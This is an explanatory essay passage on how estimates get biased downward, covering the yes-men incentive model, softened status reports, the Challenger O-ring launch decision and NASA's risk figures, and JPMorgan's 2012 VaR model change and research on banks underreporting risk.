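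### Lowering the number on purpose

A Norwegian public agency invited bids for a software project and announced an initial budget of €25 million. Most of the bids were close to that figure. The project cost around €80 million, ran into huge problems, and was cancelled. The announced budget may have anchored the bidders, or some of them may have expected a much higher cost but bid close to €25 million to win the contract.

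The industry calls that second approach "price-to-win". In a Dutch survey, 8% of organizations said they used it as an estimation method, and in a New Zealand survey 16% did. Moløkken and Jørgensen suspect these figures are too low, because some managers don't notice how a customer's expectations affect them, some wouldn't call price-to-win a method, and some think they shouldn't be using it.

Estimators can also easily lower an estimate without leaving a record. Moløkken and Jørgensen summarize a survey in which Albert Lederer and Jayesh Prasad asked 112 American software managers and other professionals to rate, on a scale up to 5, what influenced their estimates. Comparison with past projects from personal memory came first, at 3.77, ahead of comparison with documented facts at 3.41. Intuition scored 3.38, guessing 2.76, and complex statistical formulas came last at 1.49. An estimator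 working from memory can get a lower number by recalling a different project, whereas lowering a formula's result requires changing an input, which a colleague can find.

People who deliberately shade an estimate know both the number they believe and the number they report. The transit planner who told Martin Wachs about lowering cost estimates for an elected official must have known that the first figure was higher. But the seminar participants who answered 99 hours did not have a figure of 456 hours in mind, and they would presumably have said 99 again if a colleague had asked in complete confidence for their real estimate.

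Protecting staff who speak up can help against deliberate lowering of estimates, but it does little about anchoring. Deliberate lowering may leave an earlier, higher estimate in an email or an old spreadsheet. When estimators know the wanted number before they start, their first figure is already low, so an auditor may have no revision to find.

### The yes-men model

Staff may slant their reports even when the manager wants the truth. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains how an ordinary bonus can lead to this.

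A company wants its staff to investigate carefully, but it often has to set their pay years before a project finishes and their estimates can be checked. In the meantime, it can compare a worker's estimate with the manager's own opinion. If the manager has studied the same project, a careful worker's estimate should usually be closer to that opinion than a careless worker's, so paying for agreement rewards care. This stops working when the worker can guess the manager's opinion, because agreeing with it is easier than investigating.

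In a simplified example, a developer estimates from the evidence that a project will take 20 months. The company reduces the developer's bonus by £10 times the square of the gap, in months, between the number the developer reports and the manager's opinion. If the developer doesn't know the manager's opinion, the best guess is that it is also 20 months, since the manager is looking at the same project, so reporting 20 honestly gives the highest expected bonus.

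Now the developer learns that the manager thinks 10 months. An honest report would cost £10 × 10², or £1,000. Reporting 10 would cost nothing, but the developer dislikes misleading people. Suppose the developer would give up £30 times the square of the gap between the report and the evidence to avoid doing so. The developer then picks the report r that makes

10(r − 10)² + 30(r − 20)²

as small as possible. The answer is an average of the two figures, weighted by what each gap costs:

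r = (10 × 10 + 30 × 20) / (10 + 30) = 17.5 months

A manager who knew both weights, and knew that the developer had heard "10", could correct for this by working backwards from 17.5 to 20. In practice, the manager has to guess what the developer heard. Suppose a colleague misreported the manager's opinion, and the developer believes it is 14 months. The manager still assumes the developer heard 10, and so corrects by the wrong amount.

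| Bonus deduction per squared month | Report if the developer heard "10" | Report if the developer heard "14" | What the manager infers from the second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| £10 | 17.5 | 18.5 | 21.3 |
| £30 | 15 | 17 | 24 |
| £90 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 32 |

The developer's evidence points to 20 months in every row. As the deduction grows, the report depends less on that evidence and more on what the developer thinks the manager believes. A four-month misunderstanding then produces a twelve-month error. Without correction, the manager would read 15.5 months, which is also wrong.

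Larger bonuses give the developer more reason to investigate, but the developer may then reveal less of what they learn. Prendergast shows that firms may therefore do best to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in exchange for honesty. His model also predicts more centralized decisions, which makes sense because a manager who mostly hears their own opinion repeated has less reason to consult others.

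Ewerhart and Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a worker under an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, will both work hard and report truthfully. This weakens the claim that incentive pay must corrupt reports. It is less reassuring about companies where a manager decides bonuses and promotions by general impression, since nobody there has designed a contract to keep reports honest.

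The bonus in the example can lower the estimate even if the manager doesn't want a low figure. If the manager's opinion were 30 months instead of 10, the same bonus would raise the estimate. Estimates fall when managers are more optimistic than their staff, or when staff mistake a manager's hope for an opinion. So a manager who wants honest estimates has a reason not to share an opinion until staff have submitted their estimates.

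### Bad news on its way up

Once work starts, status reports replace the estimate, often with a simple rating of green, amber or red. The people who write the reports usually know more about the project than the people who read them, and they know that readers welcome a green rating.

In a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on new computer systems in government agencies, respondents were more likely to bias these reports when the project was large. Large projects may also overrun the most, though the evidence is mixed. Among the surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen compared, two found larger overruns on larger projects, but one of those was Standish's, and a third found overruns equally likely at every size. Another study found that whether project managers reported selectively to their executives depended directly on the executive's power, how well the executive communicated, and how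 far the manager trusted the executive. The executive's knowledge of software development had an indirect effect.

Slight reluctance to pass on bad news at each level of management can keep a serious warning from reaching the top. Suppose a team honestly reports that its project is in serious trouble, and the report passes through four managers. Each has an 80% chance of passing it on unchanged and otherwise softens it to "manageable", and nobody later restores the original wording. The warning then reaches the top intact only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

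If 30 of a company's 100 projects are in serious trouble, about 12 of them will be reported to executives that way. The other 88 projects will look manageable, but about 18 of them, or one in five, will also be in serious trouble, and the executives won't be able to tell which ones from the reports.

Managers can also make a project look worse than it is, perhaps to get more staff or to take credit for a rescue later. *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) covers bias in both directions. If some managers exaggerate problems while others hide them, executives can't correct the reports by assuming that every one is slightly too optimistic.

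Such a rule would also penalize honest managers. If a manager truthfully reported amber, executives would react as if the project were red, with extra meetings and perhaps a threat to the budget. That would give the manager a good reason to report green next time.

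## The Space Shuttle: failure probabilities and the Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets, had recommended waiting for warmer weather. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation after a private discussion of about half an hour. We know who said what because the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) began questioning the engineers and managers within weeks.

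The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He reported this in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report.

### How NASA stopped calculating the risk

At the start of the Apollo Moon program, NASA generally accepted risk analysis as a way to choose some mission features, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001). Then one analysis put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". NASA's Administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm", and the agency stopped producing such estimates, as the NASA engineer Harry Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*.

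The prediction was far too pessimistic. Apollo crews landed on the Moon six times and nobody died in space, although a fire had killed three astronauts during a launch pad rehearsal. Jones thinks that knowing the bad odds made everyone unusually careful, which would mean the numbers had been useful. The head of reliability and safety for Apollo instead concluded that "Statistics don't count for anything" and that careful design reduces risk. His reaction was understandable after such an inaccurate forecast, but it left NASA without a way to notice that its next spacecraft was dangerous.

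The shuttle carried its crew beside the fuel tank instead of on top of it, and had no escape system. It also had much less support in Congress than Apollo, so NASA had to win support for it. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) quotes a retired official who said that some people at NASA "began to confuse desire with reality" and assessed risk by what they thought was acceptable.

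NASA had to calculate the risk when it planned to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium, on the shuttle. A contractor's study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. The study's sponsor at NASA instead assumed much lower rates, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers complained of an "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction" and thought the boosters' track record suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center did its own analysis and put the probability of booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

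The contractor's study is a clear example of an estimate being lowered. The first figure for the failure probability was 1 in 40, but NASA used one at least 25 times lower, and the reviewers found "no quantitative justification at all" for the change. NASA took more care over rockets that carried people, which could have justified some reduction, but how much was disputed.

### What the two figures imply

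Feynman began with a count by Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of the failures were on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets. He thought that NASA might get the rate slightly below 1 in 100 by choosing and inspecting parts with special care, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two boosters, so a risk of 1 in 100 per booster meant a risk of about 1 in 50 per flight from the boosters alone.

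NASA had answered this kind of argument in a 1985 document about the plutonium launches. Its officials wrote that the failures were of unmanned rockets, whereas the chance of success with people aboard was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also wrote that manned programs relied on "engineering judgment" and unmanned ones on numerical probabilities. They justified this by pointing to the historical success of manned flights, so they were relying on a track record while rejecting Ullian's. When Feynman asked engineers for their judgment, it was very different from management's.

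The engineers did not all agree either. For the shuttle's three liquid-fuel main engines, Feynman collected these estimates of the chance of failure:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

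The manufacturer's engineers' estimates of the probability of failure were closer to those of NASA's management than to those of NASA's engineers. So having a product to defend may have affected people's estimates more than whether they were engineers or managers.

The shuttle eventually flew 135 times. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia in 2003, and *Space Shuttle Case Studies* (Post, 2014) calculates a failure rate of 1.5%. If we assume for simplicity that every flight was equally risky, we can compare the estimates with that record. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) reports a later risk analysis that gave 90% confidence that the true figure lay between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76. The table includes both ends of that range.

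| Chance of losing the shuttle on one flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 230 (later analysis, low end) | 0.6 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 76 (later analysis, high end) | 1.8 | 53% |

Two losses are too few to show which of the last three rows is most accurate, but they nearly rule out the first. Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early years. Near the end of the program, NASA looked back and estimated the risk on the first flights at roughly 1 in 10.

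Before the accident, managers could point to 24 flights without a loss. That was weak evidence of safety, because if the risk of loss were 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 79%. Even at a risk of 1 in 9, it would be about 6%.

The accident was much stronger evidence. If management had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000. If the engineers had been right, it was 22%, nearly 900 times higher. Someone who had been 90% sure of management's figure before the accident, and had given the engineers' figure the other 10%, should have been 99% sure afterward that the engineers were right. Yet after the accident, NASA's chief engineer still thought the risk "would be 10 to the minus 5", or 1 in 100,000, "based on engineering judgment". Repairing the boosters could justify a lower figure for later flights, but hardly one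 a thousand times lower than the engineers' figure.

Feynman offered two explanations for management's number and did not choose between them. Managers may have strategically understated the risk to assure the government of success and keep the money coming. Or they may have sincerely believed the number, which would mean that they hardly talked to their own engineers. The Galileo study is better evidence of pressure on an estimate than the gap between managers' and engineers' numbers, because the study's reviewers could see that somebody had set the historical data aside.

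### How the acceptable damage grew

Thiokol shipped each booster to Florida in segments, and workers joined them at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each of these "field joints" against the burning gas inside. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings.

Hot gas damaged an O-ring in a booster joint on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. On some flights gas ate away part of a ring, which the engineers called erosion, and on some it got past the first ring before it had sealed, which they called blow-by. As the damage got worse, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable, according to the Rogers Commission. In early 1984 Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away would still seal. The margin was about 5%, and NASA kept flying.

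In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint, further down the booster, lost 0.171 inches to erosion, almost twice the supposed maximum. It had never sealed, and only the second ring held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal launch constraint, meaning that NASA had to resolve or explain the problem before flying again. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He attributed the failure to a leak test before launch that had used too little pressure and missed a bad ring, and said a stronger test would catch such rings. But NASA and Thiokol knew that stronger leak tests could blow holes in the protective putty, which contributed to erosion.

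NASA also kept relying on a backup seal that it had officially judged unreliable. A 1977 test had shown that pressure bent the joints open, and Marshall's engineers warned repeatedly that the second ring might then fail to seal. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup. But in February 1985 officials still told the top-level review that the risk was acceptable partly because of "redundancy".

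That review came after the coldest flight so far, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) and hot gas damaged several of them. Thiokol's 18-page analysis for Marshall's managers had warned that cold made blow-by more likely. The material on the subject had been reduced to one page by the time it reached NASA headquarters, and that page did not mention temperature.

Feynman was especially scornful of a claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three". The claim rested on a flight in which a ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test. Feynman argued that a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam does not have a safety factor of three. The beam was not supposed to crack at all, so the design is flawed and the next crack may go deeper.

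The main engines had a similar history, though their problems did not cause the accident. NASA seems to have started with a rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time being certified. It then applied the rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. Some turbine blades cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the factor of two. Finally, people argued that a cracked blade had not failed unless it broke. Feynman conceded that this last argument might be true. All of these changes had plausible reasons and made it easier to certify flights on time.

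### The evening of 27 January

Lawrence Wear, a NASA manager at Marshall, seems to have been the first to ask about the cold. High winds had postponed the launch, and at about 1 p.m. Florida time he asked a Thiokol manager whether the company had any concerns about the low temperatures forecast for the next morning, according to the Rogers Commission's chronology. Engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah met that afternoon and were alarmed by the forecast of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time, far colder than at any previous launch.

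Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the plant to involve Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, because this should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". In the first conference call, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon to launch. Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood this as a recommendation to delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. Reinartz decided not to take the matter to a higher level.

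The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the launch site in Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that cold hardens the rubber, so sealing the joint becomes like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A hard ring would take longer to move into place. Thiokol had told Marshall the previous August that the second ring could be relied on for only the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. After that the joint opened, and by 330 milliseconds the second ring had only a slight chance of sealing. If the first ring was slow to seal and then failed, the second might not work as a backup.

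Boisjoly's main evidence was the flight at 53°F, after which he had found jet-black soot between the rings. Someone replied that there had also been soot after a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly answered that there had been much less of it. When the others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness". Lund then presented the conclusion that they should not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F.

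Mulloy challenged the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy also said something close to "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission that people had quoted this out of context. He could not remember when he had said it, and thought that only those with him in Florida had heard it. He said his point was that Thiokol wanted to invent a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it.

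Mulloy's objection had some merit. Nothing was known to happen at 53°F in particular; it was the coldest the rings had been on any flight. McDonald said he could see why NASA disputed that limit. But he understood that the boosters had been approved only for temperatures of 40°F to 90°F, and he did not see how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F. The launch temperature of 26°F was below both limits. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because such a huge mass of fuel would hardly cool even after hours in extreme cold.

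Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. He then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted thirty minutes. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, began by saying they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers and stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through to them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot again. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers.

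Mason testified that one important point raised in the private discussion was that Thiokol had once cut 0.125 inches out of a ring and it had still sealed. This test had already been part of the case for a flight in 1983. It concerned how much rubber a ring could lose, while Boisjoly was worried about how fast a cold ring would move.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line. He said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. After the call McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers in Florida, and said he would not want to be the one explaining the decision to a board of inquiry.

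Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program. They discussed the booster recovery ships and the ice on the launch pad, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the Commission that the O-ring issue was a matter for his own level and that they had resolved it. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald told the Commission that the conference call had taken place.

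In the best-known part of the testimony, Lund explained why he changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The burden of proof had moved from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to wait. Nobody had announced the change, and it seems not to have been deliberate. Lund said he did not notice it until days later.

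Feynman pointed out in the hearing that the engineers could not have met this standard, even though they were right. All six of the boosters' field joints were cold, but only one failed. If Boisjoly had claimed to prove that cold joints fail, the five that held the next morning would have been counterexamples.

### What the flight record could have told them

The managers looked at past temperatures that night, but only for flights with O-ring damage. The Commission's table lists temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F for flights with damaged or overheated rings in the field joints. These temperatures show no obvious pattern and seem to support the people who said that temperature did not matter.

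The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are added, because all of them took place at 66°F or above:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The table leaves out one flight whose boosters sank. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage is 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4%. Someone could work this out by hand during a conference call. The calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff for the coldest flights was chosen after seeing the results.

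The pattern remains if we count only the flights after NASA raised the pressure of the leak test on the field joints in 1984. All 4 of the cold flights had damage, compared with 2 of the 11 warmer ones, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 1%. The higher test pressure could otherwise have explained the pattern, because all the cold flights came after the change. A University of Waterloo statistics course uses the Challenger episode to show the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data.

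The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley made a fuller analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how a probability depends on something else. In its simplest form, if p is the chance that a ring is damaged and t is the temperature, it finds the numbers a and b for which

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

fits the past flights best. A negative b means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. Dalal and colleagues found strong evidence of such an effect. They then estimated how likely damage was to end in disaster. At 31°F, the temperature of the joints at launch, they put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13% or more. At 60°F, it would have been about 2%.

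Nobody had the 13% figure that night, and anyone could fairly have objected that it assumes the curve continues in the same way where there are no flight data, since the coldest previous flight was 22 degrees warmer. There was also some reassuring evidence from Thiokol's ground tests, in which motors fired at 40, 45 and 49°F had no O-ring damage, although those motors lay on their sides and workers had smoothed the putty on at least some of them. Mulloy also cited two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, but these used a test device rather than a real joint.

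Thiokol and Marshall already had contrary evidence. In 1985 Thiokol had squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, roughly as a joint opens at ignition. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. A joint has to seal within a fraction of a second. Thiokol had sent these results to Marshall in August.

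The people on the call could have known that cold was associated with damage, that cold rubber springs back slowly, and that they had no flight experience anywhere near 26°F. They couldn't have known that the joint would fail, and failure was unlikely. If the risk was 13%, nobody could have proved that the launch was safe or that it would end in disaster. Whichever side had to prove its case would lose, so the unnoticed switch in the burden of proof that Lund described was enough to decide the matter.

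### Pressure, habit or a bad chart

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly also thought the managers had been under heavy pressure to launch. NASA wanted 24 flights a year but had managed only nine in 1985. In July of that year, Boisjoly had warned that Thiokol could lose the booster contract to a competitor if it did not solve the O-ring problem.

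Some of those involved disagreed. Mason said that Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks had made little difference to him, since managers deal with such comments all the time. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Lund said that Hardy's reaction "made me ponder" what he had missed, which could mean that he was honestly trying to learn from it. An analyst does have some reason to recheck work that appalls an experienced customer. But in half an hour Thiokol's managers found only an old test that did not address the problem, so pressure explains the reversal better than learning does.

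It explains the years before less well. Jones recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan at first expected to find managers breaking rules under competitive pressure, but concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. She wrote, "It was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster." NASA's procedures allowed it to accept a known risk after a formal review, and it had done this repeatedly with the O-rings. Each accepted flight made the damage seem more ordinary, until people no longer saw it as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

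Vaughan's account fits the growing limits on erosion and the repeated waivers. It also helps explain why Mulloy defended his decisions in public after seven people had died, and he seems to have believed what he said. If he had thought he was hiding a deadly flaw, he probably would not have told the Commission that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings. But the account can't explain everything, because some people did break rules. NASA required managers to report launch constraints to the level above Marshall, and the Commission found that they had not. Aldrich testified that the program also required that critical problems be brought to him.

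The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Normalization explains why Marshall's managers found the 53°F limit absurd when they heard it. Saying so to a company that depended on their business put pressure on it. The Commission's version is still the better known, and *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, says it "has dominated discourse about Challenger".

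Jones blames NASA's decision to abandon risk analysis much earlier, during Apollo. That helps explain how managers could believe the risk of failure was 1 in 100,000 and why NASA built a shuttle without an escape system, but it does not explain the decision to launch Challenger. Even if everyone on the call had accepted a risk of 1 in 100 for an average flight, they would still have had to work out how much the freezing weather raised it.

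The statistician Edward Tufte criticized the engineers' charts. He thought NASA would probably have decided differently if Thiokol had shown the O-ring damage and temperature for all flights together, according to a consultancy's summary of his view, Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In 2002 the philosopher Wade Robison, writing with Boisjoly and two others, defended the engineers, arguing that Tufte had misunderstood their argument and credited them with data they did not have that night. Boisjoly had a stake in the dispute, but the testimony supports him that Tufte misunderstood the argument. Boisjoly was arguing that cold rings seal late and let soot past, which a chart of all kinds of damage would have only partly shown.

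Tufte is right that the flights missing from the charts mattered, and a better chart might have helped Lund keep his position. But Thiokol's existing charts were good enough to persuade Lund, and Kilminster had accepted the engineers' advice. Both men opposed the launch in front of NASA, their customer, and then changed their minds during the break, although the charts had not changed.

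## JPMorgan in 2012: a new model that halved the reported risk

In January 2012 an office of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, cut its reported trading risk from $132 million to $66 million overnight by switching to a new model for calculating it. The office made the switch when the old model showed it was over its risk limit. Its trades later lost at least $6.2 billion.

Two investigations reconstructed what happened. A task force of the bank's own managers reported in January 2013, and in March the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a 300-page report that included many internal emails. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the task force's findings, warned that regulators and others "may have a different view of the facts".

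### Value at risk

The new model halved the office's reported value at risk, or VaR, which is the loss a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 95 days in 100. A bank with a VaR of $100 million should lose more than that on about five trading days in every hundred, and the loss on any of those days could be $101 million or $5 billion. The Financial Times, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It’s Time to Kill VaR* (2012), made the common mistake of calling VaR "a measure of maximum possible daily losses".

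Analysts estimate VaR from past price movements, and they have to decide how many years of data to use, how much positions offset each other, and how to price contracts that rarely trade. Competent analysts make these choices differently, so a bank that wants a lower figure can often find a defensible model that produces one. The main check is to count the days on which losses exceeded the VaR. If that happens on 20 days in 100 instead of the expected five, the model understates the risk.

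### The breached limit

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London also held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In the first three months of 2012, the traders tripled the portfolio's net face value from $51 billion to $157 billion.

In mid-January the office exceeded its own VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, received the breach notices. He and the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, agreed to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. They learned from the request for the increase, before reviewers had approved the new model, that it was nearly ready and would cut the office's VaR by 44%, to $57 million.

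Patrick Hagan, a mathematician in the office, built the new model. He reported to Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the traders and had asked for it. According to the task force, Hagan had never built a VaR model before and did not get enough help. The Model Review Group, which was outside the office, had to approve his work. On 23 January Hagan emailed Martin-Artajo that he should "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". A few days later one of the office's risk officers predicted that the limit problems would end when the model took effect the following Monday.

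The reviewers approved the model that Monday, 30 January. They had noticed that staff would calculate the VaR on spreadsheets, a process they called "error prone", according to the trade magazine CFO. They asked the office to automate it, but the office never did. They also required little testing against past losses. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of the pressure, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook flaws.

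If the old model's $132 million was right and the portfolio's daily gains and losses followed a bell curve, losses would exceed the new figure of $66 million on about one day in five, instead of one in twenty. The office's limit stayed at $95 million. The traders had been 39% over it, and now they could take on 44% more risk before reaching it.

### A sum instead of an average

Hagan's spreadsheets calculated how much each market rate had moved relative to its level. They subtracted the old rate from the new one, then divided by the sum of the two when they should have divided by the average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10. Dividing by the average, 105, gives 9.5%, while dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%.

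The task force thought this error had probably halved the volatility that the model measured. It could not say how much the error had lowered the VaR, because it was unclear whether the error affected every type of contract. If it did, it could account for the entire overnight fall.

The bank found the problems only after the losses had grown. On 10 May Dimon announced a loss of $2 billion, called the new model "inadequate" and said the bank would return to the old one. Naked Capitalism noted that the bank revised the office's first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million. The bank had published the lower figure in April without mentioning that the model had changed.

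Under the old model, the office's average VaR for the quarter would have been over its limit. That might not have stopped the traders, because they and their managers disregarded several other limits in the same months, according to Metrick (2019), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. But when Ina Drew, the head of the office, learned on 23 March that the portfolio had breached another limit the day before, she immediately ordered the traders to stop. Repeated VaR notices to Dimon might have led to that order weeks earlier.

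In late February or early March, a separate model estimated that the portfolio could lose about $6.3 billion in a very bad year. Peter Weiland, who ran market risk for the office, wrote that the figures looked "like garbage" because they were two to three times the previous ones. It was reasonable to question a jump of that size, but the office's VaR had just halved, and its staff had been impatient to start using that result. The actual loss was very close to $6.3 billion, though that may have been luck.

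### What the emails prove about motive

The emails show that people in the office wanted a lower VaR, knew the new model would produce one, and pressed the reviewers while the limit was breached. They do not prove that anyone designed the model to reach a particular number or introduced the division error on purpose. The Senate subcommittee found that the office's staff repeatedly attacked unwelcome risk measures and proposed changes that would lower them. The bank's board called the losses "a serious mistake".

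JPMorgan also had legitimate reasons to want a new model. It had begun work on one in 2011, before the breach, partly because new international capital rules were coming. The old model approximated how the portfolio would respond to market movements, while the new one was supposed to reprice the positions in full. Martin-Artajo thought the old model was too conservative, as some VaR models are. If losses almost never exceed a model's figure, the figure is too high and a better model should lower it. The reviewers could have checked this by comparing both models with a long run of actual losses, but the office lacked the data, and they accepted less evidence.

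The division error could easily have been innocent and still have gone unnoticed because it gave the result people wanted. If Hagan had made the opposite mistake and doubled the VaR, the office would have been far over its limit, and somebody would probably have gone through the spreadsheets that week. His actual mistake lowered the VaR, as the office needed, so nobody had a reason to check.

Replacing the method is an especially easy way to lower an estimate, because nobody has to defend changing the number itself. The transit planner who spoke to Martin Wachs had to lower a cost he believed in, whereas JPMorgan's staff only had to argue that the new model was better than the old one, and its design may have been. Changing a threshold has a similar effect, as a later section on Anthropic discusses. A bank can reduce the danger by running both models side by side for a few months and rescaling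 the risk limit. If the new model halves the VaR of the same positions, a limit of $95 million should become $47.5 million until someone has shown that the old figures were too high.

Some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job, CFO reported. After the losses, the board asked for more systematic reports on model approvals and gave one of its committees a say in hiring and firing the bank's chief risk officer. The board also set Dimon's pay for 2012 at $11.5 million, half the previous year's, according to JPMorgan Chase.

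### Do other banks do this?

Regulators make banks fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under the Basel rules, an international agreement on bank regulation, many large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A lower risk estimate therefore reduces the capital a bank needs, which saves it money and helps most when it is short of capital. If banks bias their risk estimates downward, those with little capital should do it more.

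Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, tested this on trading risk by counting how often banks' losses exceeded their reported VaR, using data from the United States, Canada and Europe for 2002 to 2013. When a bank's capital fell, it had substantially more of these violations in the following quarter. Their first draft (2014) reported three times as many violations after a one-standard-deviation fall in capital.

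An honest model can also produce many violations if markets suddenly become more volatile than anyone expected. Begley and colleagues' slides separate the two causes roughly like this:

actual risk − reported risk = honest forecasting error + deliberate understatement

Both terms may grow in a crisis, when markets become more volatile just as banks lose capital. Begley and colleagues found the most underreporting during periods of stress across the whole financial system, so those periods are weak evidence on their own. They also used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly, which strengthens the case that the incentive causes the underreporting.

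### Several banks, one borrower

Loans allow a better comparison, because several banks often share one large loan and each of them estimates the probability that the borrower will default. Write p for the true probability. Bank A's estimate is then

report_A = p + bias_A + error_A

and the same goes for bank B. Subtracting one from the other removes p:

report_A − report_B = (bias_A − bias_B) + (error_A − error_B)

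Over thousands of loans, the random errors should mostly cancel out and leave the difference in bias. The researcher doesn't need to know how risky any borrower was. News about a borrower doesn't matter either, because all the banks are rating the same company at the same time. This avoids the problem with the railway forecasts, where critics could always say that the project had changed.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used confidential data on 14,870 shared loans and the risk estimates of 15 very large banks between 2010 and 2013. It compared each estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

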